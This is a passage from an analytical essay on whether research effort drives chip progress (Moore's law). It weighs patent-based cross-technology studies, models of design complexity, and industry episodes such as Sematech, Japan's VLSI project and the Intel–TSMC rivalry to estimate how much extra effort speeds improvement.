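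Erdil and colleagues also tested the model by fitting it to the first 80% of the record and predicting the rest. The version with research effort gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the version without it did, which is useful but not overwhelming support. Developers may also have run more tests when a line of work looked promising, in which case progress would partly explain effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and did not find one.

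The simple ratio of growth rates can mislead. For chess, it gives an r of 2.4, about three times the maximum likelihood estimate of 0.83. The ratio works best when both series grow steadily, so the error is probably smaller for chips, where effort and transistor counts stayed closer to their trends.

The remaining tests covered four other areas of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), and programs for solving logic problems and linear optimisation problems. For each, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of improvement, and they measured research effort by the number of people who wrote relevant papers. The Bayesian method narrowed r usefully but gave little information about λ. In computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so doubling the number of researchers could make progress anything from a fifth faster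 to more than sixty times as fast. These estimates also assume that λ is positive, so they cannot test whether it is 0.

The test can distinguish the hypotheses for chips only if research effort departs from its trend for long enough to detectably change performance growth. Suppose an industry whose research effort has been growing 7% a year keeps its staff constant for five years. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, growth in chip performance falls from 35% to 26% a year. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, growth falls to 30%, and if the calendar-time hypothesis is true, it stays at 35%. Five years is only about two process nodes, so a single late node could easily hide the difference.

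### Estimates of λ from other fields

Studies of countries and firms offer many more observations but are less directly related to chips. Sequeira and Neves's 2020 meta-analysis, which combines published estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research inputs, puts the average λ at about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort would speed up progress by only 15%, shortening a two-year doubling time for chips to about 1.7 years. If r is still 5, the industry would gain about 0.7 extra doublings in the first ten years, compared with 2.9 if λ is 1.

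*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. The patent results of Fort and colleagues imply a λ of about 0.3 to 0.5, which is within that range.

The average may be too low for a whole industry that doubles its effort and sustains it. Many of the underlying studies measure progress by counting patents, which is a rough measure. Estimates also tend to be higher when researchers measure effort by labour, and when they use instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for badly measured effort and for progress attracting more research. Both patterns suggest that measurement error lowers some of the other estimates. But estimates from rich countries alone, where most chip research takes place, tend to be lower. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that the published estimates may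 not be a fair sample of all results.

Even if λ is low, the eventual gain may not be small, because β may also be low. The same two economists analysed how existing knowledge affects new research. Erdil and colleagues describe the result as only weakly diminishing returns, which corresponds to a small β.

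## Comparisons across technologies: does the level of effort matter?

Research effort on a single technology rarely departs far from its trend, so the technology's history alone gives a poor estimate of λ. Effort varies widely between technologies, however, and if it drives progress, one might expect those with the most research to improve fastest. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and several colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Their results are the best evidence for the view that each technology improves at its own pace, regardless of effort.

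### Twenty-eight technologies

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compared performance in 28 domains with the date and with the number of patents. A domain is the set of products that do one job using one body of knowledge, so batteries, capacitors and flywheels are three domains that all store energy. Rates of improvement ranged from 3% to 65% a year. A steady exponential trend accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance in every domain, while a power law based on patents accounted for less than half of that variation in nine domains.

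In the working paper behind the study, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that performance followed an exponential trend even in domains where the number of patents had not grown exponentially. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the effort view. They concluded that Moore's law describes long-run progress through new designs better than experience curves do, and that experience curves may suit a single design made in a single factory.

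Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) dispute that the rates are constant, arguing in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that progress in computing has been faster than exponential. The recent slowdown in transistor density also departs from a constant rate, but in the other direction.

### Which patents go with fast progress

In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) asked why some of the 28 domains improve faster than others. They calculated ten features of each domain's US patents issued from 1976 to mid-2013, using the number of patents as their measure of research effort. The table shows how each feature correlated with the rate of improvement. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated.

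| Feature of the domain's patents | Correlation with improvement rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average date of the patents they cite | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Citations received in total | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of citations that come within three years | 0.39 | 0.04 |
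| Share of patents with more than 20 citations | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Share of citations to scientific and other non-patent literature | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Reliance on patents from other domains | 0.11 | 0.57 |

In fast-improving domains, patents cite recent work, and other inventors soon cite those patents. Early citations and the average year of publication together accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. Benson and Magee think that important and recent ideas produce both the citations and the progress, and do not claim that the citations cause the progress.

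The correlation with the number of patents narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but this doesn't show that there is no relationship. With only 28 domains, the 95% range runs from about −0.05 to 0.63, so a moderately strong link is quite possible. The counts range from 154 patents to 149,491 for integrated circuits, which gives a few huge domains a lot of influence over the result. They also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between domains, since splitting a domain in two would halve its patent count without changing how fast its products improve.

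Benson and Magee raise some of these doubts themselves. They note that effort could be measured by revenue, R&D spending, production experience or hours worked. They leave open the possibilities that effort doesn't explain the differences between domains and that they measured it badly.

Their preferred explanation is a "rising sea", in which science and inventions from everywhere are equally available to every domain, and the nature of each technology determines how much it can use. About 90% of the citations in a domain's patents go to patents outside it, so most of the knowledge a domain uses comes from elsewhere. If the "rising sea" explanation is right, doubling the staff of the chip industry alone would achieve less than doubling research in every field that chips draw on. But somebody still has to turn an outside discovery into a working chip, and citations do not measure how much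 work that takes.

Later studies predict a technology's improvement rate from the centrality of its patents. A patent's centrality measures how often it lies on a chain of citations linking two other patents. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found that centrality accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) applied a similar formula to 1,757 domains covering 97% of US patents. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and an increase of 0.1 in a domain's average raises its predicted rate by 86%. The predictions range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8% a year, for a type of network-management software.

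Singh and colleagues report that the predicted improvement rates of 1,757 technology domains depend little on how many patents each domain has. This is weaker evidence against the importance of effort than it seems, because nobody measured actual progress in most of these domains. The finding shows only that patents in large domains are not much more central than those in small ones. *Dynamic Structures of Knowledge Production* (2025), on hydrogen technologies, says the citation network determines the rates, which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

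One study from the same group suggests that research effort matters. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that became much cheaper or better before anyone sold them, so experience in commercial production cannot explain the gains. They attribute the gains to deliberate R&D, through new materials, process changes and smaller features. In a later essay, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk credits new materials with most of the rapid improvements. The 2015 study does not measure how much faster the technologies would have improved with more researchers, but the gains seem unlikely to have happened without any.

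### A model built from combined ideas

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers an explanation for both the steady trends and the differences between domains. Its model starts with a pool of working ideas, such as using repeated internal reflection to carry light along a glass fibre. In the model, inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, often by analogy with another field.

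In each period, every idea gets on average one chance to combine with another, so a pool of N ideas allows N/2 attempts. If a share P of them succeed, the pool grows to

N · (1 + P/2)

With P at 0.25 and one period a year, the pool grows by 12.5% a year, or 11.8% compounded continuously. Combining the same basic ideas would eventually exhaust the possibilities. If no new idea may use the same basic idea twice, ten basic ideas allow only 1,023 ideas in total, and twenty allow about a million. Science adds new basic ideas, and better instruments help science. When new basic ideas arrive too rarely, the pool grows in bursts separated by long pauses.

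Domains differ in how easily they can absorb new ideas. Changing one part of a product usually affects others, and designers keep the change only if the whole product improves. If N ideas are available and each part affects d parts, counting itself, the number of ideas a domain absorbs grows in proportion to N^(1/d). Doubling the available ideas doubles the number absorbed when d is 1, but increases it by only 26% when d is 3.

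Technologies also differ in how much they gain from a change in size. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost roughly with its surface area, so capacity per dollar rises in proportion to its width. In a chip, halving the width of each feature doubles the speed and fits four times as many transistors into the same area, an eightfold gain. If widening the furnace or shrinking the chip's features by a factor of k improves performance by a factor of k^a, then a is about 1 for the furnace and 3 for the chip.

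Writing K for the growth rate of the pool of ideas, the model gives

improvement rate = a · K / d

If *K* is 11.8%, a chip with *a* = 3 and *d* = 1 would improve 35% a year, and a machine with *a* = 1 and *d* = 3 would improve about 4%. The 35% matches the historical rate only by accident, because Basnet and Magee chose *P* for convenience. They think *d* could plausibly reach about 6, and *a* is three or four times higher for chips than for engines. Together, these differences allow rates to vary by a factor of about 18 to 24, close to the 22-fold range in the data.

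Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the model's claim that interactions between parts slow progress. They counted six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 domains. These words often describe a change in one part causing trouble in another. Domains with fewer of them tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the rate and the inverse of the word count. The measure is crude, but the result supports the claim. Chips have an advantage because their circuits carry very little power, which makes it easier to keep one part from disturbing another. Engines and other power-carrying machines have more waste heat and other side effects.

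### Where effort went in the model

Basnet and Magee write in the conclusion of the 2016 paper that the level of effort in a domain "is not important in the rate of progress". They list this among the known facts that support the model, not as a result derived from it. The evidence for it is the patent correlation described above.

The model could hardly have contradicted this, because it has no variable for the number of people working in a domain. Every new idea is instantly available to every domain, and each domain absorbs what its design allows, regardless of how much work anyone does. The model does include effort across technology as a whole, since the number of attempts to combine ideas rises in step with the pool of ideas. Basnet and Magee call this assumption critical and defend it by citing growth in patents, engineers and R&D spending. They write that without it, the growth of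 ideas "would be choked off".

Relaxing that assumption shows how much work it does. Suppose inventors make M attempts a year, whatever the size of the pool. The pool then gains P·M ideas a year, so its percentage growth is P·M/N, and performance grows at

(a/d) · P · M / N

Doubling M immediately doubles the rate of improvement, but as N rises, the same number of attempts yields a smaller percentage gain. This is the law of motion with λ = 1 and β = d/a. If attempts grow at a constant rate, performance eventually improves at a/d times that rate, which is the steady-growth formula for diminishing productivity. Basnet and Magee's formula has the same form but uses the growth of the pool instead of the growth of attempts.

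So the model is compatible with research effort driving progress, at least across technology as a whole. Basnet and Magee agree that more overall effort in science and invention would speed up progress in every domain. It is still unclear how much one industry can gain by expanding its own research while the rest of the pool grows as before.

### Design complexity and the number of attempts

Basnet and Magee took their treatment of interactions from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009), whose model includes effort explicitly. In the model, a designer picks a part at random, draws new costs for it and the parts it affects, and keeps the change if their combined cost falls.

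With a single part whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a new draw beats the current cost c is c itself. A successful draw halves the cost on average. Each attempt therefore lowers the cost by about c²/2, and progress slows because improvements become rarer as the cost falls. For a product with many parts, the general result is

dc/dn = −k · c^(γd+1)

Here n is the number of attempts, k is a constant, and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a part. Taking performance A as 1/c, with S attempts a year, this becomes

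(dA/dt)/A = k · A^(−γd) · S

This is again the law of motion, with λ = 1 and β = γd. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the rate of improvement at first, and the return to research is 1/(γd). If γd is 3, each doubling of total attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, which is typical of published experience curves. More complex designs still gain from extra effort, but they gain less.

For chips, a β of 0.2 would require γ to be 0.2 or less, since d is at least 1. With γ at 1 and a single part, halving the cost halves the chance that the next attempt lowers it further. With γ at 0.2, the chance falls by only 13%. Blind trial and error would have to stay remarkably productive for γ to be that low. McNerney and colleagues note that a skilled designer should do better than random search. Chipmakers also gain from making everything smaller, which this model leaves out.

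When some parts of a product affect many more parts than others do, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. The product then improves in occasional jumps separated by long pauses. Extra designers would help most if they could work on that part, but the model assigns attempts at random.

McNerney and colleagues' model measures effort by the number of attempts at improvement, which nobody records. They mention cumulative production, investment, R&D spending and even time as possible substitutes, but say the best choice is in serious dispute. Their model therefore explains how effort could drive progress but doesn't test whether it does.

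### Levels and growth

Under the diminishing-productivity hypothesis, the steady rate of progress is λ/β times the growth rate of effort and does not depend on the level of effort. Finding no link between the level of effort and the rate of progress would therefore not refute the hypothesis, even with perfect measurement.

Suppose battery research has 100,000 effective researchers and chip research has 10,000, and both workforces grow 7% a year. Let λ be 1 in both industries, and β be 2 for batteries and 0.2 for chips. Batteries then improve 3.5% a year and chips 35%. Doubling the staff of either industry would at first double its rate of improvement, to 7% for batteries and 70% for chips. Eventually, batteries would be half a doubling ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and chips five doublings ahead. Someone who only compared the two industries might miss this effect and conclude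 that researchers make no difference, because the battery industry has ten times the staff and a tenth of the progress.

Comparing batteries with chips doesn't isolate the effect of staff from the other differences between them. Funding decisions could distort the comparison further, since governments may spend more on a technology because its progress has stalled, while investors may prefer one that is already improving quickly.

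The lack of a clear link between the level of effort and the rate of improvement is more of a problem for the constant-productivity hypothesis. If researchers in every field were equally productive, improvement rates would be proportional to staff numbers. The number of patents varies almost a thousandfold between domains, but improvement rates vary only 22-fold and are at best loosely related to patent counts. The hypothesis could hold only if researchers were far more productive in some fields than in others, and always would be.

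The 2014 finding about domains without exponential patent growth is a more serious challenge to diminishing productivity, since it concerns the growth of effort. But a good exponential fit is weak evidence of a constant rate, because a domain can slow down a lot and still fit well. If a chip industry with λ at 1 and β at 0.2 were improving 35% a year and then kept its research staff constant for thirty years, its rate of improvement would fall to 11% a year by the end. A straight line through the logarithm of its performance would still account for about 98% of the variation, far above the 70% that Magee and colleagues required.

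### A regression that could decide

A better test would follow each domain over time and ask whether its progress speeds up when its own research effort rises. For domain i in period t, the regression is

ln(growth rate) = αᵢ + τₜ − βᵢ · ln A + λ · ln S + error

The constant αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between domains, including design complexity and how analysts drew the domains' boundaries. The term τₜ accounts for anything that affects all domains in the same period, such as a change in patent law or a general advance in science. Each domain has its own βᵢ because difficulty rises at very different rates across industries. The estimate of λ therefore relies on the remaining variation in each domain's own effort.

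A λ of 0 would support the calendar-time hypothesis, or a version of the rising sea hypothesis in which a domain's own research hardly matters. A clearly positive λ would be evidence against both, and the choice between the other two hypotheses would then depend on the βᵢ. If effort suddenly rose by half in a domain improving 35% a year, the rate should rise to about 52% if λ is 1 and about 43% if λ is 0.5.

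The analyst would need to average growth rates over several years, because measured performance sometimes doesn't change, which gives a growth rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The model should include a delay between effort and performance, since research takes years to reach a product. The analyst would also need changes in effort unrelated to the technology's prospects, such as cuts to military research after a war. Otherwise the estimate of λ would be too high, because promising fields attract more money.

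*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* provides public data that could be used for a rough estimate of λ, with yearly patent counts as S. R&D spending divided by wages would be a better measure of S, because patents measure research output rather than input. The estimate would be an average across technologies, and λ could be lower for chip manufacturing, where researchers wait a long time for test wafers, than for technologies that are quicker to test.

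## Episodes in the chip industry when effort or pace changed

Chipmakers set their research budgets partly by how fast they expect chips to improve. If they spend whatever it takes to keep to a schedule, rising R&D is a result of Moore's law rather than its cause. Periods when effort or pace departed from its trend are therefore better evidence than the long period when R&D and chip performance rose together, as long as something other than progress caused the change.

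### Budgets that follow the schedule

Suppose firms want chips to keep improving at a rate g and hire as many researchers as that takes. Rearranging the law of motion gives the effort they need:

S = (g/θ)^(1/λ) · A^(β/λ)

Effort then has to rise as chips improve. With g at 35%, λ at 1 and β at 0.2, it has to rise 7% a year, which is close to the actual rate.

If a process node turns out to need 20% more work and firms hire 20% more engineers to deliver it on time, effort rises while the pace stays the same. A regression would put λ near 0 even if its true value were 1. A heater with a thermostat produces the same pattern in data. It burns more fuel on cold days to keep the room at 20 degrees, so someone who compared fuel use with room temperature would find no relationship and might conclude that the heater does nothing.

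R&D budgets can also follow sales. American chip firms spent 12.3% of their sales on R&D in 1989. If that percentage stayed fixed, better chips would raise sales and therefore research spending, even if the researchers had contributed nothing to the improvement. This would make estimates of λ too high.

People in the industry describe the schedule as a source of pressure. In the 1997 Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said that firms know they have to stay on the curve to remain competitive, "so they put the effort in to make it happen." Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on R&D that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and Moore put the whole industry's spending at $20 billion to $30 billion. He also said that advances engineers once made fairly casually now took teams of PhDs. This is close to the diminishing-productivity hypothesis, with budgets growing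 to compensate. Yudkowsky similarly suspected that Intel sized its research budget to match the expected pace.

In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm explains how such a schedule can sustain itself. He says that through the 1980s, each firm believed its competitors would bring out new chips on the Moore's law timetable, and so had to do the same. A slower timetable might have been more profitable for everyone, but no firm could risk adopting it alone.

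Suppliers had to keep the same timetable. A chipmaker cannot use a finer printing machine if the light-sensitive coating it needs is two years late. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and several close associates promoted Moore's law heavily because Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment. They also helped set up the industry's roadmaps, which were shared plans listing the technologies each future node needed, when they had to be ready, and the unsolved problems that could delay progress. The American industry published its first roadmap in 1992, and the roadmaps became international after 1997.

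The self-fulfilling account of Moore's law has limits. Mollick (2006) finds the law's reputation for reliability hard to reconcile with its actual performance. The industry's roadmaps often underestimated the pace. In 1994, planners expected a new node every three years, but the next one arrived a year early. In 1999 they again expected a return to three years, and the next node came after two. If the forecasts had simply been self-fulfilling, the slower pace would have returned. Moore's explanation was that every firm tried to beat the curve.

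The self-fulfilling prophecy account also assumes that effort matters, because a prophecy can fulfil itself only if people can change the outcome. Firms that kept to the schedule by trying harder are therefore evidence against the calendar-time hypothesis, but we cannot tell from their testimony how much harder they had to try.

### Sematech and the two-year node

A new node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, then about every two years until 2014. Flamm (2020) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that each node made the narrowest lines on a chip about 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor. The faster pace therefore raised the growth rate of transistor density by half, from about 23% to 35% a year. This is the clearest acceleration in the industry's history, and growth accounting that assumes a constant 35% leaves it out.

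Finer lines were only one source of progress, however. In the three-year period, each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the last. Flamm attributes a factor of 2 to finer lines and about 1.4 to larger chips, which leaves another 1.4 for better circuit design. Introducing nodes faster did not necessarily increase the gains from all three.

The best-known explanation for the change is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip firms formed in 1987 while losing ground to Japanese rivals. Its budget was about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the US Defense Department. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and members lent more than half of the 400 technical staff. Sematech at first tested equipment and methods on its own production lines. It then moved towards paying equipment makers to develop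 better machines, and spending on this work rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang 2003) describes a plan that SEMATECH's managers adopted in 1992 to shorten the time between nodes. The first national roadmap appeared the same year, and within a few years the industry was introducing a new node every two years. The timing is consistent with the plan having worked, but it does not show that the industry was doing more research.

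Sematech's members may even have spent less on R&D than they would have without the consortium. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other American chip firms, using records of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, each firm's age and conditions in each year. They estimated that membership reduced the ratio of R&D to sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of 1.4 points implies that members would have spent about $2.5 billion in 1991 without the consortium, instead of $2.2 billion. The $300 million saving was about 9% of all R&D in the sample.

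The reduction suggests that firms shared results and stopped paying to repeat each other's experiments. In Irwin and Klenow's model of sharing, members do the same amount of useful research for less money, so progress would not accelerate. Even if members had put all the savings into new projects, useful research would have risen only about 14%. With λ at 1, that would shorten the time between nodes from three years to about 2.6, not to two.

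These estimates are fragile. Flamm and Wang found substantial errors in the reported results. With more firms and more years of data, the estimates still varied considerably between versions, although on balance they pointed to a modest cut in members' R&D. The comparison also misses any effect that Sematech had on all firms equally. Neither study could show whether the equipment makers, which received much of the money, increased their own research. Irwin and Klenow also looked for an effect on members' productivity, but the figures varied too much from year to year for them to detect one.

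### Who accelerated: Intel or its suppliers?

Pillai (2013), in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, traces the acceleration to equipment makers. In the model, equipment improvements arrive at random, and a chipmaker waits until it is far enough behind the best machines to justify buying new ones. Pillai estimates that Intel adopted every fourth improvement, and that improvements arrived at a rate of 0.92 a year between 1971 and 1989, 1.96 a year in the 1990s and 1.90 a year from 2001 to 2008. The corresponding time between Intel's nodes fell from more than four years in the first period to about two years in the later periods.

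The apparent doubling of the equipment makers' pace comes from only 13 intervals between Intel's nodes, and Intel was not a typical customer. After leaving the memory business in 1985, it fell two to three years behind the memory makers in manufacturing. Flamm calculates that it was still three years behind in 1991, one year behind in 1995 and level in 1997. Intel closed the gap by adopting a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. A firm that is behind can do this without equipment makers inventing any faster, because the machines it needs already exist.

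Intel's steps were also larger in the early years. Its narrowest lines shrank from 10 micrometres in 1971 to 1 micrometre in 1989, or 13% a year, and then to 0.18 micrometres by 1999, or 17% a year. By this measure its progress sped up by about a third, much less than the doubling Pillai estimates. But catching up cannot explain why the two-year pace continued after 1997, when no firm was ahead of Intel.

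Pillai also considers whether the internet boom of the 1990s was responsible. In the model, stronger demand makes a chipmaker buy new equipment more often but in smaller steps, so the average pace stays the same. Intel's steps did shrink slightly after 1989, from an average cut of about 40% in line width to about 30%. Pillai treats their size as roughly constant and rejects the explanation, adding that stronger demand could not account for a decade of faster growth in performance. This conclusion depends on assuming that demand did not affect how fast equipment makers innovated. If the boom led them to hire more engineers, who then produced improvements sooner, Pillai would have found the same result.

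Pillai does not settle what role Sematech played. Flamm also points to growing competition from Korean and Taiwanese firms, and doubts that anyone can separate the effects of the roadmap's planning from those of its announcement. Once suppliers believed the industry was moving to two-year nodes, each had a reason to have its own part ready.

### Japan's VLSI project

Japan's VLSI (very large-scale integration) project ran from 1976 to 1980. The government and five companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba, spent about ¥70 billion on it (roughly $300 million at the time), and the government paid about two fifths of that. The project is in one respect a better test than the 1990s, because a government decision raised research effort for a defined period.

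New nodes kept arriving about every three years during the project and for more than a decade afterwards. Japanese firms moved ahead of American ones in manufacturing, as US producers later admitted. Extra research in a country that is catching up can change who leads without changing how quickly the leader advances.

The VLSI research may have affected costs more than the timing of nodes. Flamm calculates that finer lines and better circuit design alone would have reduced memory prices by about 30% a year. Prices actually fell 37% a year from 1975 to 1985 and about 20% a year from 1985 to 1994. Flamm suggests that Japanese firms had learned to process wafers more cheaply, building partly on the VLSI research.

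Prices also fall when new firms enter a market or demand is weak, and reliable data on processing costs from those years are scarce. Japan's advance also had other causes. In the 1997 interview, Moore called his law the best thing he had ever done for the Japanese industry. Once its firms saw memory capacity quadruple with each generation, they could plan for where the industry was going. The project also brought rival firms together, so effort and coordination rose at the same time. The episode is weak evidence that research reduced costs, and it gives no sign that research brought the next node sooner.

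### Competition between AMD and Intel

Competition could speed up progress by forcing firms to spend more on research, or slow it down by reducing the profits that pay for research. The economist Joseph Schumpeter emphasised the second effect. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More*, modelled competition in computer processors, where AMD was Intel's main rival. In their model, both firms choose prices and research spending, while customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait for something better or cheaper.

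In "Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?" (2011), Goettler and Gordon found that innovation would have been 4.2% faster without AMD, but higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. If chips were improving 35% a year, a 4.2% faster pace would raise that rate to about 36.5% and shorten the doubling time by less than a month.

The result comes from a simulated market without AMD. It concerns how much firms choose to invest, not how much progress a given investment produces, so it cannot give a value for λ. But if the estimate is roughly right, rivalry between these two firms had too little influence to explain a change as large as the move to two-year nodes. Competition from Korea and Taiwan differed because it brought new factories and research teams into the industry.

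### Downturns

Chip sales collapsed in 2001 and fell again in 2009, but research spending hardly fell, so these recessions are a weak test of whether research effort drives progress. A large cut in research would have made them a better test, because a collapse in sales has little to do with how hard the next node is. Intel reported that its sales fell 21% in 2001, while its R&D spending slipped only from $3.9 billion to $3.8 billion. In 2009 its sales fell about 7% and its R&D spending stayed at about $5.7 billion.

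Intel had good reasons not to cut. A new node takes years to develop, and a firm that dismisses its engineers in a slump may have nothing to sell in the recovery. Moore described similar behaviour in manufacturing, where memory makers kept their plants running during a slump, lowered prices and waited for demand to return.

The pace of new nodes also changed little. In Pillai's data, Intel took three years to introduce its next node after 2001, but followed with new nodes in 2005 and 2007. The average interval between nodes was 2.10 years from 2001 to 2008, compared with 2.03 in the 1990s. Intel then introduced two more nodes by 2012, despite the financial crisis.

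A small cut in research would have been almost impossible to detect anyway, because ordinary production problems cause longer delays. If λ is 1 and effort falls 10% below its usual path for one year, the industry does about 10% less work on the next node that year, and the node arrives about five weeks late.

Processor performance slowed sharply after the crash of 2001. According to Pillai, it grew about 50% a year in the 1990s and about 23% a year from 2001 to 2008. But equipment makers kept delivering improvements at nearly the same pace. Sales and performance figures alone could easily suggest that the recession caused the slowdown, but the cause was heat. Intel could no longer make its processors faster as it had in the 1990s, and putting several processors on one chip made less effective use of the extra transistors.

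### Slower nodes despite record budgets

Intel introduced its 14-nanometre node in 2014 but did not ship its 10-nanometre node in volume until 2019. TSMC moved faster, but its intervals also lengthened, from about two years between its 7- and 5-nanometre nodes to about three years between its 3- and 2-nanometre nodes. The dates are for volume production, and the R&D figures below come from the companies' accounts.

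| | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| R&D in 2014 | $11.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| R&D in 2019 | $13.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| R&D in 2024 | $16.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Main nodes | 14 nm (2014), 10 nm (2019), Intel 4 (2023), 18A (2025) | 16 nm (2015), 10 nm (2017), 7 nm (2018), 5 nm (2020), 3 nm (2022), 2 nm (2025) |

Intel's record R&D budgets grew only about 3% a year between 2014 and 2019, little faster than pay, so its effective number of researchers hardly rose. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, five years of constant effort would lengthen a two-year node to about 2.7 years. Intel's node took five years, so the lack of growth in researchers can explain only a small part of the delay.

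Intel's own choices explain more. It tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single step, using older printing machines that had to pattern some layers several times. The resulting defects took years to fix.

TSMC's R&D spending more than tripled between 2014 and 2024. After adjusting for higher wages, it more than doubled, growing about 8% a year. If transistor density now grows about 7% a year, dividing that rate by the growth in R&D gives an r of about 0.9, far below the 5 that fits the earlier record. This estimate is crude because density has not grown steadily and TSMC's budget leaves out its suppliers' R&D. But it suggests that density has become much harder to improve than it would be with a constant β of 0.2. Computation per dollar has kept growing quickly, so the same conclusion need not apply to chip performance as a whole.

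Besides physical difficulty, weaker coordination may have contributed to the slowdown. Flamm reports that Intel and other firms apparently left the international roadmap around 2012. The order of events fits this explanation, but the firms may have left because they expected the shared schedule to fail. By then there were only a few leading manufacturers, and they had less need for a public plan.

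Factories had also become much more expensive. In 1997 Moore thought it absurd that an Intel plant in Albuquerque had cost $2.7 billion. In 2015 Samsung planned one for about $14 billion, which implies that costs doubled about every seven and a half years. The largest plants of the mid-2020s cost $20 billion or more. Costs rose more slowly than under Rock's law, an old rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. At that rate, a plant like Albuquerque's would have cost about $60 billion by 2015.

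For decades, larger wafers helped offset the rising cost of processing. Chipmakers adopted 300-millimetre wafers around 2002 and expected to move to 450 millimetres at the 22-nanometre node, but never did. More expensive factories give their owners a reason to use each node for longer, so some of the slowdown may come from firms choosing to introduce nodes more slowly than their researchers could develop them.

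### Intel against TSMC

Intel spent six times as much on R&D as TSMC in 2014 but still lost its lead. TSMC's 7-nanometre node reached volume production about a year before Intel's 10-nanometre node, which had about the same transistor density. When Intel 4 arrived in 2023, TSMC had been making 5-nanometre chips for three years. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that research spending has no effect or is even harmful.

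Intel's R&D budget covers processor design and software as well as manufacturing research, while TSMC leaves design to customers such as Apple and Nvidia. In their narrow count, Bloom and colleagues attributed only 8% of Intel's 2010 R&D to semiconductor devices. The same share of its 2014 budget would be about $0.9 billion. By that estimate, TSMC, which spends most of its R&D on manufacturing, would have outspent Intel by about two to one.

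The true ratio is probably somewhere between these extremes, since patents are a poor guide to the cost of developing a manufacturing process. TSMC's lead could be evidence for or against the view that effort drives progress, depending on how one measures effort.

Intel and TSMC also buy machines from ASML and other equipment makers, so they share much of the research behind their nodes. The difference between them was partly in when they used it. TSMC began printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which can draw finer lines in a single pass, in 2019. Intel first used it in volume in 2023. More engineers might have helped Intel, but deciding earlier to use the new machines might have helped just as much.

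### Estimating λ from the 1990s

The move to two-year nodes is the only one of these episodes in which effort and pace both seem to have risen substantially. It therefore offers the best chance of estimating λ, though a rough one. Suppose the growth of effort rises once and for all, and ρ is the ratio of the new growth rate of effort to the old one. Solving the law of motion gives the growth rate of chips t years later:

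g(t) = g₀ · ρ / (1 + (ρ − 1) · e^(−λ·g_S·t))

g₀ is the original growth rate of chips and g_S is the new growth rate of effort. β drops out because the formula assumes steady progress before the change.

Flamm's figures for the size of the American chip industry can serve as a proxy for research effort. Chip manufacturing made up 0.13% of US national income in 1975, 0.26% in 1985 and 0.70% in 1995. If firms spent a constant share of their output on research, effort relative to national income grew about 7% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 10% a year from 1985 to 1995. Firms also seem to have raised that share. In Irwin and Klenow's sample, average R&D rose from 8.0% of sales before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards. If that increase were spread over ten years, it would raise the 1985 to 1995 growth rate to about 13% a year.

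The table shows how much faster chips should have been improving by 1995 as a result. Density growth actually increased by about 50%.

| λ | Speed-up from growth in chip output alone | Speed-up with the higher R&D share as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 31% |
| 1 | 23% | 55% |

If λ is 1 and the higher R&D share is real, research effort could explain the whole acceleration without Sematech or the roadmap. If λ is 0.2, effort explains at most a quarter of it, and coordination or competition must account for the rest. Both readings are plausible, and it is also plausible that λ is 0 and coordination caused all of the acceleration.

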